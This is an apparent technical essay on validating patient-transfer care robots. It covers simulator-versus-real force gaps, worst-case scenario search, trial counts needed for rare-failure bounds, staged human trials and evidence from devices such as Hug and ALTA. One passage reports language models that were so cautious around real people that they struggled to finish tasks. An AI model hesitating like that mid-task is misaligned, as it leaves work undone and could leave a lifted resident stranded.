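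The gap between the first two columns of figures is the most useful result. In about 75 of the 500 runs, the best controller turned the patient over but broke a safety limit, and the constant strong push did so in about 400. A test that recorded only whether the patient ended up face up would have counted all of these as successes. The best controller exceeded the twist limit by at most 1.7 degrees. But the limit was a convention, so 11.7 degrees might be harmless in one patient and 8 might be too much in another.

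Training on varied bodies raised the average success rate by only 6.5 percentage points, but results differed between patients. The fifth body carried more of its weight below the waist than the training bodies did, and the controller trained on one body could not bring it to the final position. A maker should therefore report results for each type of patient as well as the average.

Williams and colleagues also retrained the controller without the spinal penalty. It completed 59.1% of rolls, but none stayed within the limits, and the peak twist was 25 degrees. A learned controller apparently doesn't learn gentle handling unless its reward penalizes rough handling, which is a good reason to add force and joint-angle terms to AIREC's reward.

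The injury results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 31% in the movement of an injured joint, but that figure comes from bodies with part of a limb amputated. For an intact body with an injured joint, the best reduction was 7%, at one joint of the left leg, while movement of the shoulder and hip rose by 4% and 3%. The forces act mainly on the trunk, so the limbs fall freely under gravity. If the resident had a painful shoulder, the robot would need to support that arm with a hand or a strap, and retraining could not replace that support.

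The amputation tests show how badly a controller can fail outside its training. With part of the left leg missing, the standard controller completed only 19% of rolls, compared with 97% after training on such bodies. Amputees belong outside the operating envelope until someone has tested the controller for amputation, even though they might look like lighter and easier patients.

### Better bodies and better clothes

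A body model can reveal an injury only if it includes the body part involved. The rolling model has a spine with three joints, but its head and upper trunk form one rigid piece, so it cannot show whether the neck bends too far. Its joint ranges come from people aged 25 to 39. AIREC's figure has a neck joint, but it is made of spheres and cylinders without skin, so it cannot show skin tears. Before running tests, engineers should check that the model can calculate whether each handling limit is exceeded. Limits it can't check have to be tested on the mannequin.

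The simulated person should also exert force back on the robot when touched. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a humanoid trained with a partner whose body has weight and can collide with things, so each touch produces a reaction force. The reward favours forces within a comfortable range and penalises force on parts of the robot that should not be touching anyone. A partner that only replayed a recorded movement would have produced no such forces to reward or penalise.

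Friction deserves more attention than it gets. Miller and colleagues do not list it among the things they varied in training, and they dressed their mannequin in jeans, which care-home residents seldom wear in bed. Measuring friction takes only a padded board and a protractor. An engineer lays the clothed mannequin on a sample of the arm's padding and tilts the board until the mannequin starts to slide. The tangent of that angle is the friction coefficient. If a nightdress slides at 14 degrees, the coefficient is 0.25, which is below the 0.3 assumed in the example claim. The engineers would then have to narrow the claim, change the padding or carry the resident at a smaller tilt. They should repeat the measurement with damp fabric, an incontinence pad and a slide sheet left in place by mistake, then train and test the controller across the whole range of measured coefficients.

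A useful mannequin for this transfer would weigh 50 kg, with the weight in the right places, and would sag between the arms as a limp person does. Its joints would also resist near the end of their range. Peiros and colleagues have built one such joint, a motorised shoulder they call a physical twin. It reproduces the movement of the shoulder blade as well as the ball and socket. Within a chosen range the ball-and-socket part moves freely, and beyond it the motors push back with a torque of

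$$\tau = -k\,\theta_e$$

where $\theta_e$ is the angle past the limit and $k$ is a stiffness. The range is a setting in software, so the same device can imitate a healthy shoulder in the morning and, in the afternoon, that of a stroke patient who can raise her arm only 70 degrees. It also records its own angles and torques, which nobody can measure directly inside a volunteer's shoulder.

Peiros and colleagues checked it by putting a load cell, which measures force and torque, between the shoulder and a robot arm. Across nine combinations of range and stiffness, the typical error was between 0.019 and 0.086 newton-metres. At a stiffness of 1 newton-metre per radian, going 10 degrees past the limit produces only 0.17 newton-metres, so the larger error would be about half of that torque. The shoulder-blade mechanism can sustain a force of 30 newtons, far less than the 245 newtons that half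 the resident's weight would exert. The device can therefore test whether a robot detects the end of a joint's range, but not whether it does so while carrying a heavy body. Testing that would require a full-weight mannequin with stronger versions of these joints.

### Checking the simulator against measured forces

During AIREC's replay, the joints followed their commanded positions with only a small lag, so a video of the real robot would look much like the simulation. However, the torques in the arms differed substantially from those in the simulation. Torque determines how hard the arms press on the patient, so a simulator can reproduce a movement accurately without correctly predicting whether it would hurt.

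Engineers can check the simulator by running the same lift on a mannequin with pressure sensors on its back and thighs and comparing the forces. Suppose the simulator predicts a peak of 240 newtons under the back, and five real lifts give 255, 270, 262, 281 and 257. The simulator is too low by 25 newtons on average and by 41 in the worst lift. With a limit of 300 newtons, a simulated lift that peaks at 265 looks safe, but the real force could reach 306. The engineers can correct the average error and add a margin for the scatter, but five lifts are far too few to show how large the scatter can get.

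A comparison between simulated and real lifts holds only for lifts like the ones the engineers measured. If they measure the robot only at a third of its full speed, they don't know the simulator's error at full speed. They should also measure bad lifts, for instance with one arm too close to the knees, or with the mannequin slipping a few centimetres onto the mattress. Simulators are most likely to be wrong about these events, and if a simulator has matched only successful lifts, there is little reason to trust its predictions about failures.

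### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its effort on transfers that go well. A better way to find weaknesses is to have software look for the worst case:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \in Z}\; \rho_{\min}(z)$$

Here $z$ is a scenario, such as a particular combination of weight, friction, starting position and spasm timing. $Z$ is the operating envelope, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest safety margin during the simulated transfer. The software tries some scenarios, finds which bring the margin closest to zero, and tries variations on those.

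When only a few quantities vary, a simulator can test every combination. Five quantities with ten values each make 100,000 scenarios, which a simulator that runs 2,048 at once, like AIREC's, would finish in 49 batches. Ten quantities make ten billion scenarios, so the search has to be selective. A selective search can stop at a local worst case and miss a more dangerous one elsewhere, so failing to find a dangerous scenario does not prove that the robot is safe.

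Each failure the search finds needs to be repeated on the mannequin, because some will be caused by faults in the simulator. The engineers can then retrain the controller, but they should test it on new scenarios, since it may have learned only to pass the old ones. The share of failures in the search can't be used to estimate the failure rate in a care home, because the search deliberately picks rare and difficult combinations of conditions.

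Incident records are another source of difficult cases. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) started from US hospital records of injuries. One AI model turned each record into a scenario with a possible action, and another criticised the result until the action was neither obviously safe nor obviously reckless. People then judged the answers. The same method could turn reports of hoist accidents into simulated transfers with a rolling wheelchair or a badly placed leg.

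Some hazards never turn up in a search because nothing measures them. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an example in which an AI agent improved the instructions and tools it used to control a robot gripper. Part of the gripper's finger sat 12 mm below the tip, but the software reported only the tip's position. In six test runs, the agent brought the tip to 12 mm above the table. This left almost no clearance, and the finger could touch the table as the gripper closed. The agent could learn that those runs were unsafe, but not how much clearance it needed. AIREC has a similar gap because its network does not track the person's hands or head. The test mannequin therefore needs sensors in the places where the robot has none.

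### When a language model chooses the actions

AIREC's controller takes no spoken instructions. A care home might prefer a robot in which a language or vision model receives the request, selects an action and passes the movement to a lower-level controller. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that works this way. Such a model needs its own tests, because even a gentle lift is dangerous if the model starts it with the wrong patient.

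On ASIMOV-2.0, a 2025 benchmark by Jindal and colleagues, the best models of the time scored above 90% at naming the likely injury in a written scenario. They did much worse at respecting a particular robot's limits. When models were given an image and a rule, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point to the objects the robot could handle, they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. One of the stronger models, shown videos of developing accidents, misjudged the last moment for a rescue by an average of about 0.75 seconds, which is longer than the 0.45 seconds a person takes to fall one metre.

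Those models are now out of date, but newer ones still make physical mistakes. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models from that autumn, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. Without added safeguards, the models caused harm or a risk of harm in 9% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water. Every task contained a deliberate trap, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use, and none of the tasks involved lifting a person.

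Zhu and colleagues also found a sim-to-real gap unrelated to physics. Some models worked smoothly in simulated scenes but became so cautious around real people that they struggled to finish the task. Testing in simulation alone would have missed this. This caution is more serious in a transfer than in most jobs, because a model that hesitates halfway leaves the resident in the air.

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. This has little bearing on a transfer, where the request is nearly always legitimate. There, the robot needs to refuse lifts it can't do safely, such as lifting a 90 kg man or someone with a new hip fracture. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark described on Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, is more relevant. It covers refusing tasks that break the robot's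 operating limits, stopping when hardware fails or a person is too close, blocking tasks that the lower-level controller can't do, and asking a human when the instruction or the scene is unclear.

The stopping test would need changing for patient handling. Hansen and Xu report that their model halts a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear, but the area is never clear while a robot is holding the resident. A suitable test would require the model to choose between holding her, lowering her and calling a carer, with a different fault in each trial. The model also should not control when the arms withdraw. It locates key moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds, and at 5 cm per second the robot would lower her almost another 5 cm in that time. A load sensor in the seat would time the withdrawal better.

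Such tests assess the model's choices but not the robot's behaviour. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, point out that benchmarks like ASIMOV leave out sensor errors, imprecise motors and disturbances that add up. They have an interest in this criticism because they work for a start-up that proposes its own certification scheme, but the results of *WorldLeague* (2026), a set of 60 simulated robot tasks, support it. In these tasks, models could understand the goal and carry out some of the steps correctly but still fail to achieve it physically.

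For patient handling, the most worrying gap is in how well models perceive force. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested whether models that learn from images and video contain information about how hard a robot is pressing on something. Most could indicate when contact occurred but not how strong it was, and the best accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in force. Training on measured forces improved the results, and the improvement carried over to a second set of recordings. A laboratory that runs hundreds of lifts with a sensor-covered mannequin would collect such measurements, and could use them both to train the model and to test it, provided that it used separate lifts for each.

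## How many trials a claimed failure rate needs

The example claim allows one drop in 100,000 transfers. Completing 300 mannequin lifts in a laboratory without a drop is weak evidence that a robot meets this limit, because a robot that dropped people a hundred times as often would still have about a 74% chance of the same result.

### The bound for a clean record

Suppose the robot drops someone in a fraction $p$ of transfers, and the outcome of one transfer has no bearing on the next. The chance that $n$ transfers in a row all go well is then $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

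$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shortcut $3/n$ works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it gets more accurate as $n$ grows. After 20 clean transfers the bound is 13.9%, so a robot that drops about one person in seven could plausibly have produced that record. After 50 the bound is 5.8%, a figure given in the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The 95% confidence level means that a robot with a true failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this robot's failure rate is below the bound.

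Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies base their success rates on only 20 to 40 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 physical trials. Showing that failures are rare takes far more. The table gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a target.

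| Failures seen | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,000 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 | about 630,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 78,000 | about 775,000 |

A robot that does 40 transfers a day would need 750 days to complete 30,000, and over 20 years for the 300,000 needed to support the example claim. The stricter rate of 1 in 560,000, derived earlier from a tolerable yearly risk of death, would require about 1.7 million transfers without a failure.

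Even a good robot can fail such a test. A robot that drops a person once in 20,000 transfers has half the drop rate allowed by a 1 in 10,000 target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 transfers without a drop. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A maker could plan a longer test that tolerates a few failures, but it has to choose the length in advance. If it stops at 30,000 transfers when there are no drops but continues to 47,000 after a single drop, a robot exactly at the limit passes 7.7% of the time instead of 5%.

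Sequential tests avoid this problem by accounting for every point at which the testers might stop. *Physical AI* describes one, for comparing two controllers, that needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods. That reduction would help, but a maker would still have to run tens of thousands of transfers.

### A proposed profile for wheelchair transfers

Eide and Holt (2026) propose test requirements for this task in *CRAB-H*, a start-up's certification method, not an adopted standard. The profile covers patients of 40 to 120 kg who can signal consent. Eide and Holt have not yet applied it to a robot. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure formula to the minimum number of trials.

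| Ability | Threshold | Minimum evidence | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Respond within 200 ms to a deviation of more than 15% from the plan, and interrupt if an unexpected force exceeds 50 N | 20 transfers | 13.9% |
| Imbalance | Detect a tilt of more than 8° from the planned movement and start supporting the patient within 150 ms | 15 simulated events | 18.1% |
| Distress | Pause within 500 ms of a verbal or non-verbal signal, and detect at least 95% of signals | 30 staged scenarios | 9.5%, or 15% after the one miss allowed |
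| Position | Place the patient within 50 mm and 5° of the target | 20 transfers | 13.9% |
| Consent | Get a clear signal before starting and at each new phase, and otherwise stop and ask a person | 25 episodes | 11.3% |

The imbalance requirement is the strictest, with "zero tolerance" for a missed event, yet it has the fewest trials. A robot that misses 10% of such events has a 21% chance of catching 15 in a row. If its maker could retake the test twice without changing anything, the chance of passing at least once would be about 50%. The profile also allows fewer than one needless interruption per 100 trials, but 20 trials are too few to confirm that rate.

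Eide and Holt acknowledge this. They print approximate bounds beside three of the requirements (19% for imbalance, slightly above the exact figure), call the 20 force trials a pilot minimum, and want operators to keep collecting evidence after the robot enters use. Relying on that later evidence is reasonable for force, where a failed trial may mean a bruise, but for falls it would mean doing much of the testing on residents.

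The most valuable part of the profile is its rule that strength in one ability cannot offset failure in another. In the example, a robot meets the requirements for force, distress, position and consent but scores 2 out of 4 on detecting imbalance, where it needs a 4. The robot therefore fails, and its maker must redesign the detector and test it on at least 15 new events. An average score could have hidden the robot's failure to notice that a resident is falling, even if it can place her within a centimetre of the target.

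Testing the detection of imbalance separately can also greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose the resident loses her balance in 1% of transfers and falls only if the robot misses it. If the robot misses 18% of these events, she could fall in about one transfer in 550. To keep falls below 1 in 100,000 transfers, the robot may miss at most one event in 1,000. Testers could show this with about 3,000 events provoked on a mannequin, instead of 300,000 whole transfers. This reduction depends on the 1% being right, on provoked events resembling real ones, and on the robot recovering safely from every event it detects.

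### What breaks the formula

The formula treats every trial as fresh evidence. In the rolling study by Williams and colleagues, 500 runs covered only five simulated bodies. If a controller copes with one build, the next 99 runs on that build add little. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of language models, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

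where $m$ is the number of runs per body and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same body. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the 500 runs would be worth about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error on the best controller's 70.2% success rate would grow from 4 percentage points to about 13. More runs would hardly help, because at that correlation five bodies can never be worth more than 50 independent runs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for people's ratings of AI systems.

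A care home has this problem too. With 20 residents and 80 transfers a day, it would reach 30,000 transfers in just over a year, but they would involve only 20 people. If the robot handles all 20 safely, it could still regularly drop up to 14% of residents elsewhere, according to the zero-failure formula.

Trials can also depend on each other because they share a robot or a room. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated test of industrial robots, runs a series of jobs without resetting the scene, so each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole series as one trial, or at least allowing for the dependence. On a care robot, a force sensor that drifts out of calibration could affect every transfer until someone notices. Testers should spread the transfers over many residents, robots and days, and report how many of each they used.

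Software updates restart the count of trials. If the maker changes the controller every month, each version completes about 1,200 transfers at 40 a day, which supports a bound of only 1 in 400 on the failure rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) says that ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars, likewise requires engineers to restart the safety process when they modify a function to reduce a risk. The maker could argue that a change to the wording on the robot's screen does not affect lifting, but it could hardly argue this about a retrained network.

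The choice of patients can bias the result further. Suppose nine in ten residents are easy to lift and the robot drops them once in 50,000 transfers, while the tenth has stiff hips and is dropped once in 500. The overall rate is about 1 in 4,600. If carers use the robot only with the easy residents during the trial, it has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 transfers without a drop, and the maker would then claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. This can happen without any cheating, because sensible carers keep a new machine away from the frailest people.

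If staff record only half of all drops, a clean record needs to be twice as long to support the same failure rate. Near misses are harder to account for than unreported drops, because a carer who steadies a slipping resident may prevent a drop that the test would have counted. The record should show every time a carer or the safety layer intervened.

The trial records should also show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study monitors that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. They found that if the records give only the number of failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. The kind of error is not always obvious. When a safety layer takes the resident back to bed, a safe outcome does not show that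 the return was necessary. Engineers have to use the sensor data recorded before the layer intervened to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

### Combining simulated and real trials

For years, car makers have looked for ways to shorten road tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposals and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Each method needs fewer trials because it adds an assumption, so a maker has to show that the assumption is easier to check than the failure rate.

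One approach is to run many simulated trials and use a few real ones to correct them. Badithela and colleagues do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of cheap predictions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i)$$

The first term is the average result of $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between $n$ real results $y_i$ and simulations $s_i$ of the same situations. For example, suppose the simulated robot drops the mannequin in 2% of 10,000 lifts. The engineers then run 100 real lifts and simulate the same 100. If the real robot drops it five times and the simulated one three times, the corrected estimate is 2% + 2% = 4%.

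Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials. The method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials when simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.72, but no fewer in a setting where the correlation was close to zero. The guarantee also requires engineers to choose the real trials at random from the situations they want to cover.

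The savings would probably be smaller for drops. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, three controllers performed matched tasks in simulation and on a physical arm. Across 12 combinations of controller and setting, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, appeared in both. Simulation is therefore better for finding out how a robot might drop someone than for estimating how often it will.

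Rare failures also weaken the correction. If 300 paired lifts produce no drops in either version, the average difference is zero. But by the same $3/n$ rule, drops that happen only in reality could still occur in up to 1% of lifts, and running more simulations would not lower that limit.

### Making rare failures more common in the test

Random simulations seldom include the dangerous cases. The legged robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs, so engineers would need some 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. Importance sampling deliberately includes more of the dangerous cases and then gives each failure less weight:

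$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{how often the case occurs in use}}{\text{how often it occurs in the test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a drop and 0 if it does not. Suppose carers leave a slide sheet under the resident in one transfer out of 1,000, and the engineers put one there in half of 10,000 simulated transfers. Each drop from a sheet then counts as 1/500 of a drop. If there are 40, they add 8 in a million to the estimated rate. An ordinary test of 10,000 transfers would have included about ten sheets and probably no drops.

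The weights are accurate only if the figure of 1 in 1,000 is, and that figure has to come from watching carers. Even if none of the 5,000 transfers without a sheet ends in a drop, the rate for that group could be as high as 1 in 1,700. The method also speeds up the search only for dangers that the engineers know about or that their software finds. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate regions of failure, where methods that overlooked the third got the failure rate wrong. For a transfer robot, the overlooked region might be transfers in which a catheter catches on the bed rail.

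In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) include some ordinary runs so that no single failure can carry too much weight, and derive a bound that holds for a finite number of runs. In a simulation of cars braking, their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary bound did. With a million runs of a simulated quadrotor, their bound was only slightly better, at 1.38% instead of 1.43%, when the true rate was about 1.37%. The software's map of the dangerous region had missed some of the failures.

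A proof could reduce the number of cases left to sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to software. Suppose a proof ruled out drops in 99% of transfers, and testers could identify the other 1% in advance. To show an overall drop rate below 1 in 10,000, they would then need to show a rate below 1% in those remaining transfers, which takes about 300 clean trials instead of 30,000. However, the proof that looked feasible for AIREC covers a few seconds of the carry, and it would have to cover whole transfers to reduce the number of trials this way.

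He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, also favour combining proof with sampling. They point out that if the sampling is done in simulation, the final bound must account for both the sampling error and any differences between the simulated and real robot and surroundings. For a transfer, that includes differences between the simulated and real resident.

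### Margins and earlier evidence

A pass-or-fail record does not show whether a safe transfer came close to a drop. Engineers can instead record the smallest safety margin in each transfer, such as the force margin that Pagliarani and colleagues define, and estimate how often it would fall below zero. This uses information from every transfer, including the safe ones.

The failure rate is hard to estimate because it depends on margins smaller than any the engineers have seen. Suppose they record the smallest force margin in each of 100 transfers, and these margins average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the force exceeds its limit about once in 32,000 transfers. If they follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails for the same mean and standard deviation, the force exceeds its limit about once in 560. A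 hundred transfers are often too few to show which distribution is right.

Extreme value theory gives a standard form for such tails, and researchers have used it to estimate crash rates from near misses between cars. But He and colleagues caution that its assumptions often fail in practice and that errors in fitting the curve can make the result unreliable. Margins are useful for pressure, tilt and slipping, where the robot usually gets close to the limit before crossing it, but they provide no information about failures that happen without warning, such as a broken gear.

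Earlier evidence can also shorten a test. An assessor might already be fairly confident in a robot because an older model with the same arms has a good record. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Muhammad extend, combines such confidence with test results while assuming the worst about everything the assessor has not specified. In a simple version, the assessor starts with confidence $c$ that the failure rate is at most $p_0$, and wants to show that it is below a higher rate $p_1$. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence is at least

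$$\frac{c\,(1-p_0)^n}{c\,(1-p_0)^n + (1-c)(1-p_1)^n}$$

If $p_0$ is 1 in 100,000 and $p_1$ is 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean transfers. One who starts 50% confident needs about 33,000, more than the ordinary formula requires, and one who starts 95% confident needs none. The result depends heavily on $c$, and the maker benefits from a high value, so an independent assessor should set $c$ before the trials begin and publish the reasons.

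This version still assumes independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops that assumption but requires the assessor to estimate how likely the trials are to be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some beliefs about correlation, a longer clean record eventually lowers confidence. Even a fairly safe robot would be expected to drop someone eventually, so if it never does, a sceptic may conclude that the trials were near-copies of one another and prove little. Testers can prevent this by varying the trials so much that nobody could reasonably think them near-copies.

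### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a limit on the error of a single prediction without assuming that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Suppose the robot has predicted the peak force in 99 past lifts, and engineers rank the 99 errors by size. The probability that the error in the next lift exceeds the 95th smallest is at most 5%. Adding the 95th smallest error to the prediction is one way to get the cautious force estimate described earlier.

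The method still needs a lot of data if the permitted probability is small. To set a limit that the next error has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding, the engineers need at least 9,999 past lifts. Those lifts and the next one must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction on a two-armed robot and lists worn parts, drifting sensors, and changes in the surroundings or in how operators behave as common reasons why exchangeability fails in use. A new resident could have the same effect.

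In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used the method to predict where a person near a robot will move, and passed the predictions to SARA shield. They report at most 9.5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, with 99.999% confidence. They also reduced the sample size to account for overlapping stretches of movement, which many robot studies don't do.

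However, the test movements came from one person, and the figure applies only to the simulated conditions. The predictions missed the position of at least one joint in up to about 1.3% of the robot's control cycles. The rate of dangerous failures was low because the simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour, and a wrong prediction rarely coincided with a collision. A resident in the robot's arms is in its path for the whole transfer, so the engineers would have to measure the failure rate again during transfers.

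## Trials with people and monitoring in use

Mannequins do not have fragile skin and cannot report pain, so the maker eventually has to test its robot on people. The sensible order, similar to that of drug trials, is healthy volunteers, then selected patients under close supervision, then routine use.

### From volunteers to residents

The table sketches a plan for the robot in the example.

| | Healthy volunteers | Selected residents | Routine use |
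|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Adults of 45 to 55 kg wearing pressure and motion sensors | Residents inside the operating envelope who can agree and say "stop" | Everyone inside the envelope |
| Entry condition | The learned controller, reacting at full speed, has passed the mannequin tests | Volunteers' measurements stayed within the handling limits, and every fallback worked with a person in the arms | An independent reviewer finds no more harm than with the hoist |
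| Protection | Backup sling, thick mats, two carers | Backup sling, two carers, a hoist beside the bed | One trained carer, a hoist nearby |
| Stop if | A measurement exceeds a limit, the grip slips, or a volunteer reports more than mild pain | A resident falls or needs treatment, or skin marks and near misses clearly outnumber those with the hoist | A resident falls, or margins or interventions change without explanation |
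| Outcomes | Pressure, joint angles, pain, fear | Falls, skin injury, pain, near misses, interventions, carer strain | The same, with a count of all transfers |
| Comparator | The same volunteer in a hoist | The same resident in a hoist | Hoists in the same home, with a counter on each |

AIREC does not yet meet the condition for trials with volunteers, because the team only replayed recordings of its controller on the physical robot.

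Healthy volunteers can go limp on request, act out a spasm and point to where the robot's forearm digs in. Engineers can use pressure measurements from these trials to correct the simulator's predictions of pressure on a real back. Volunteers are less useful for finding fall risks, since a healthy person who feels herself slipping will grab the robot. Engineers can also learn little from volunteers' skin about how an 85-year-old's would fare.

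Kyoto University has published rules for the next stage, though for a much simpler machine. They cover a planned 32-person trial of Hug, a transfer device from the Japanese company Fuji. According to the entry in Japan's trial register, jRCT's *ロボット介護機器「Hug-T1」を用いた介助者の身体的負担に対する臨床研究* (2022), the trial admits people who need help with transfers but can sit with little or no support. It excludes anyone who has broken a bone or fainted during a transfer in the past year, cannot sit for 30 minutes, has very stiff joints or frequent severe seizures, or cannot understand the study. The stopping rules include a fall during a transfer and a graze or sprain that the transfer probably caused.

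These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the people who most need lifting. The main outcome is strain on carers, not harm to patients, and the comparison is with earlier transfers by hand. A trial of the example robot should compare it with a hoist.

In one suitable design, each resident spends some weeks with the robot and some with the hoist, in random order. Each resident then serves as her own comparison, which matters because frailty varies so much between residents. Whole weeks work better than alternate days because a bruise can take a day or two to show. The nurse who inspects the skin should not know which machine the resident used that week.

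Suppose 30 residents each have two robot transfers a day for eight weeks, a total of 3,360 transfers. A robot that drops people once in 1,000 transfers has about a 97% chance of dropping someone during the trial, while one that meets the target of 1 in 100,000 has only a 3% chance. Stopping at the first drop would therefore end the trial for almost any robot with the higher drop rate, but rarely for one that meets the target. Stopping at the first graze would end nearly every trial, because frail residents get grazes whether a robot or a hoist moves them. The rule for grazes therefore has to compare how often they happen in the robot weeks and the hoist weeks.

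### Evidence from transfer devices

Several machines that carers call transfer robots have reached care homes and hospitals. Most of the published evidence is about whether staff can use them.

Hug slides two soft arms under a seated person's armpits. When the carer presses a button, it draws the chest forward until the hips rise, pivoting the person at the knees. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) compared homes new to Hug with one that had used it for over two years. Each unit had only two or three residents in the study. At one new home, the average transfer time fell from 4.6 minutes in the second week to 3.0 minutes in the fifth, and the share of transfers done with Hug rose from 13% to 30%. At the experienced home, a transfer took 1.5 minutes, and staff used Hug for 97% of transfers. The homes may have differed in other ways,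 but the new home's improvement within three weeks suggests that practice matters a good deal. The Kyoto trial involved two weeks of use and a minimum of five transfers, so it probably measured mostly beginners.

鹿児島県介護生産性向上総合相談センター, an advice centre for care homes in Kagoshima Prefecture, Japan, describes a trial of Hug and a second device in a home with 18 residents. Nobody complained of pain, but transfers improved for only two residents, and some staff never mastered the devices.

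Panasonic's Resyone is a bed that splits to form a wheelchair. In *Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance* (2022), 17 carers used it with one resident, a man in his early eighties. Before it arrived, about 60% of his transfers took two carers. That share fell to 22% after three weeks and to zero after 11 months. Staff also reported that he tended to slide forward in the seat more than in an ordinary wheelchair. This could cause the kind of delayed fall described earlier, so carers should keep checking residents after they sit down.

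The evidence on PTR Robots' lifting robot consists of users' first impressions. A Danish hospital received two of the robots in 2021 and held introductory workshops for 211 staff. *Experiences from an innovative public-private partnership* (Gaub, Kirstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a questionnaire at the end of the workshops, 93% found the robot easy to use and 94% said they would use it again. Such a questionnaire cannot show whether patients fall less often. The Robot Report names one of the paper's authors as PTR Robots' chief executive.

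ALTA, from Canada's Able Innovations, comes closest to using AI with real patients. It rolls underneath someone lying down and moves them sideways onto another flat surface. Bruyère Health in Ottawa began a pilot in June 2022 and then ordered four units, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Bruyère acquires new patient transfer devices* (2023). The article also mentions funding for a full-scale safety study. University of Ottawa's *Robotic Platform Eases Patient Transfers at Bruyère Health* explains that ALTA combines rules with machine-learning models to recognise its surroundings and check that conditions are safe before each step. The university's article also cites tests in which the shear on the skin was about five times lower than when staff lifted and slid the patient, a figure from *Measurement of Dynamic Forces Applied to Skin During Lateral Patient Transfers* (Masson,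 Larivière-Chartier and colleagues, 2024).

That result is useful because shear is the handling limit supported by the least data. But a patient on ALTA lies flat throughout, and the machine never holds her up between two arms.

### Why the comparator matters

Jung, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, tested four care robots with 22 carers. The transfer robot was an electric mobile lift, which many hospitals would call a hoist. Compared with lifting by hand, it cut the activity of the carers' back muscles from 44% to 12% of their maximum, but increased the time for a transfer from 4.5 to 14.7 minutes. The carers moved a human model because of COVID-19, so the study provides no evidence about patients, although the paper calls it a clinical trial.

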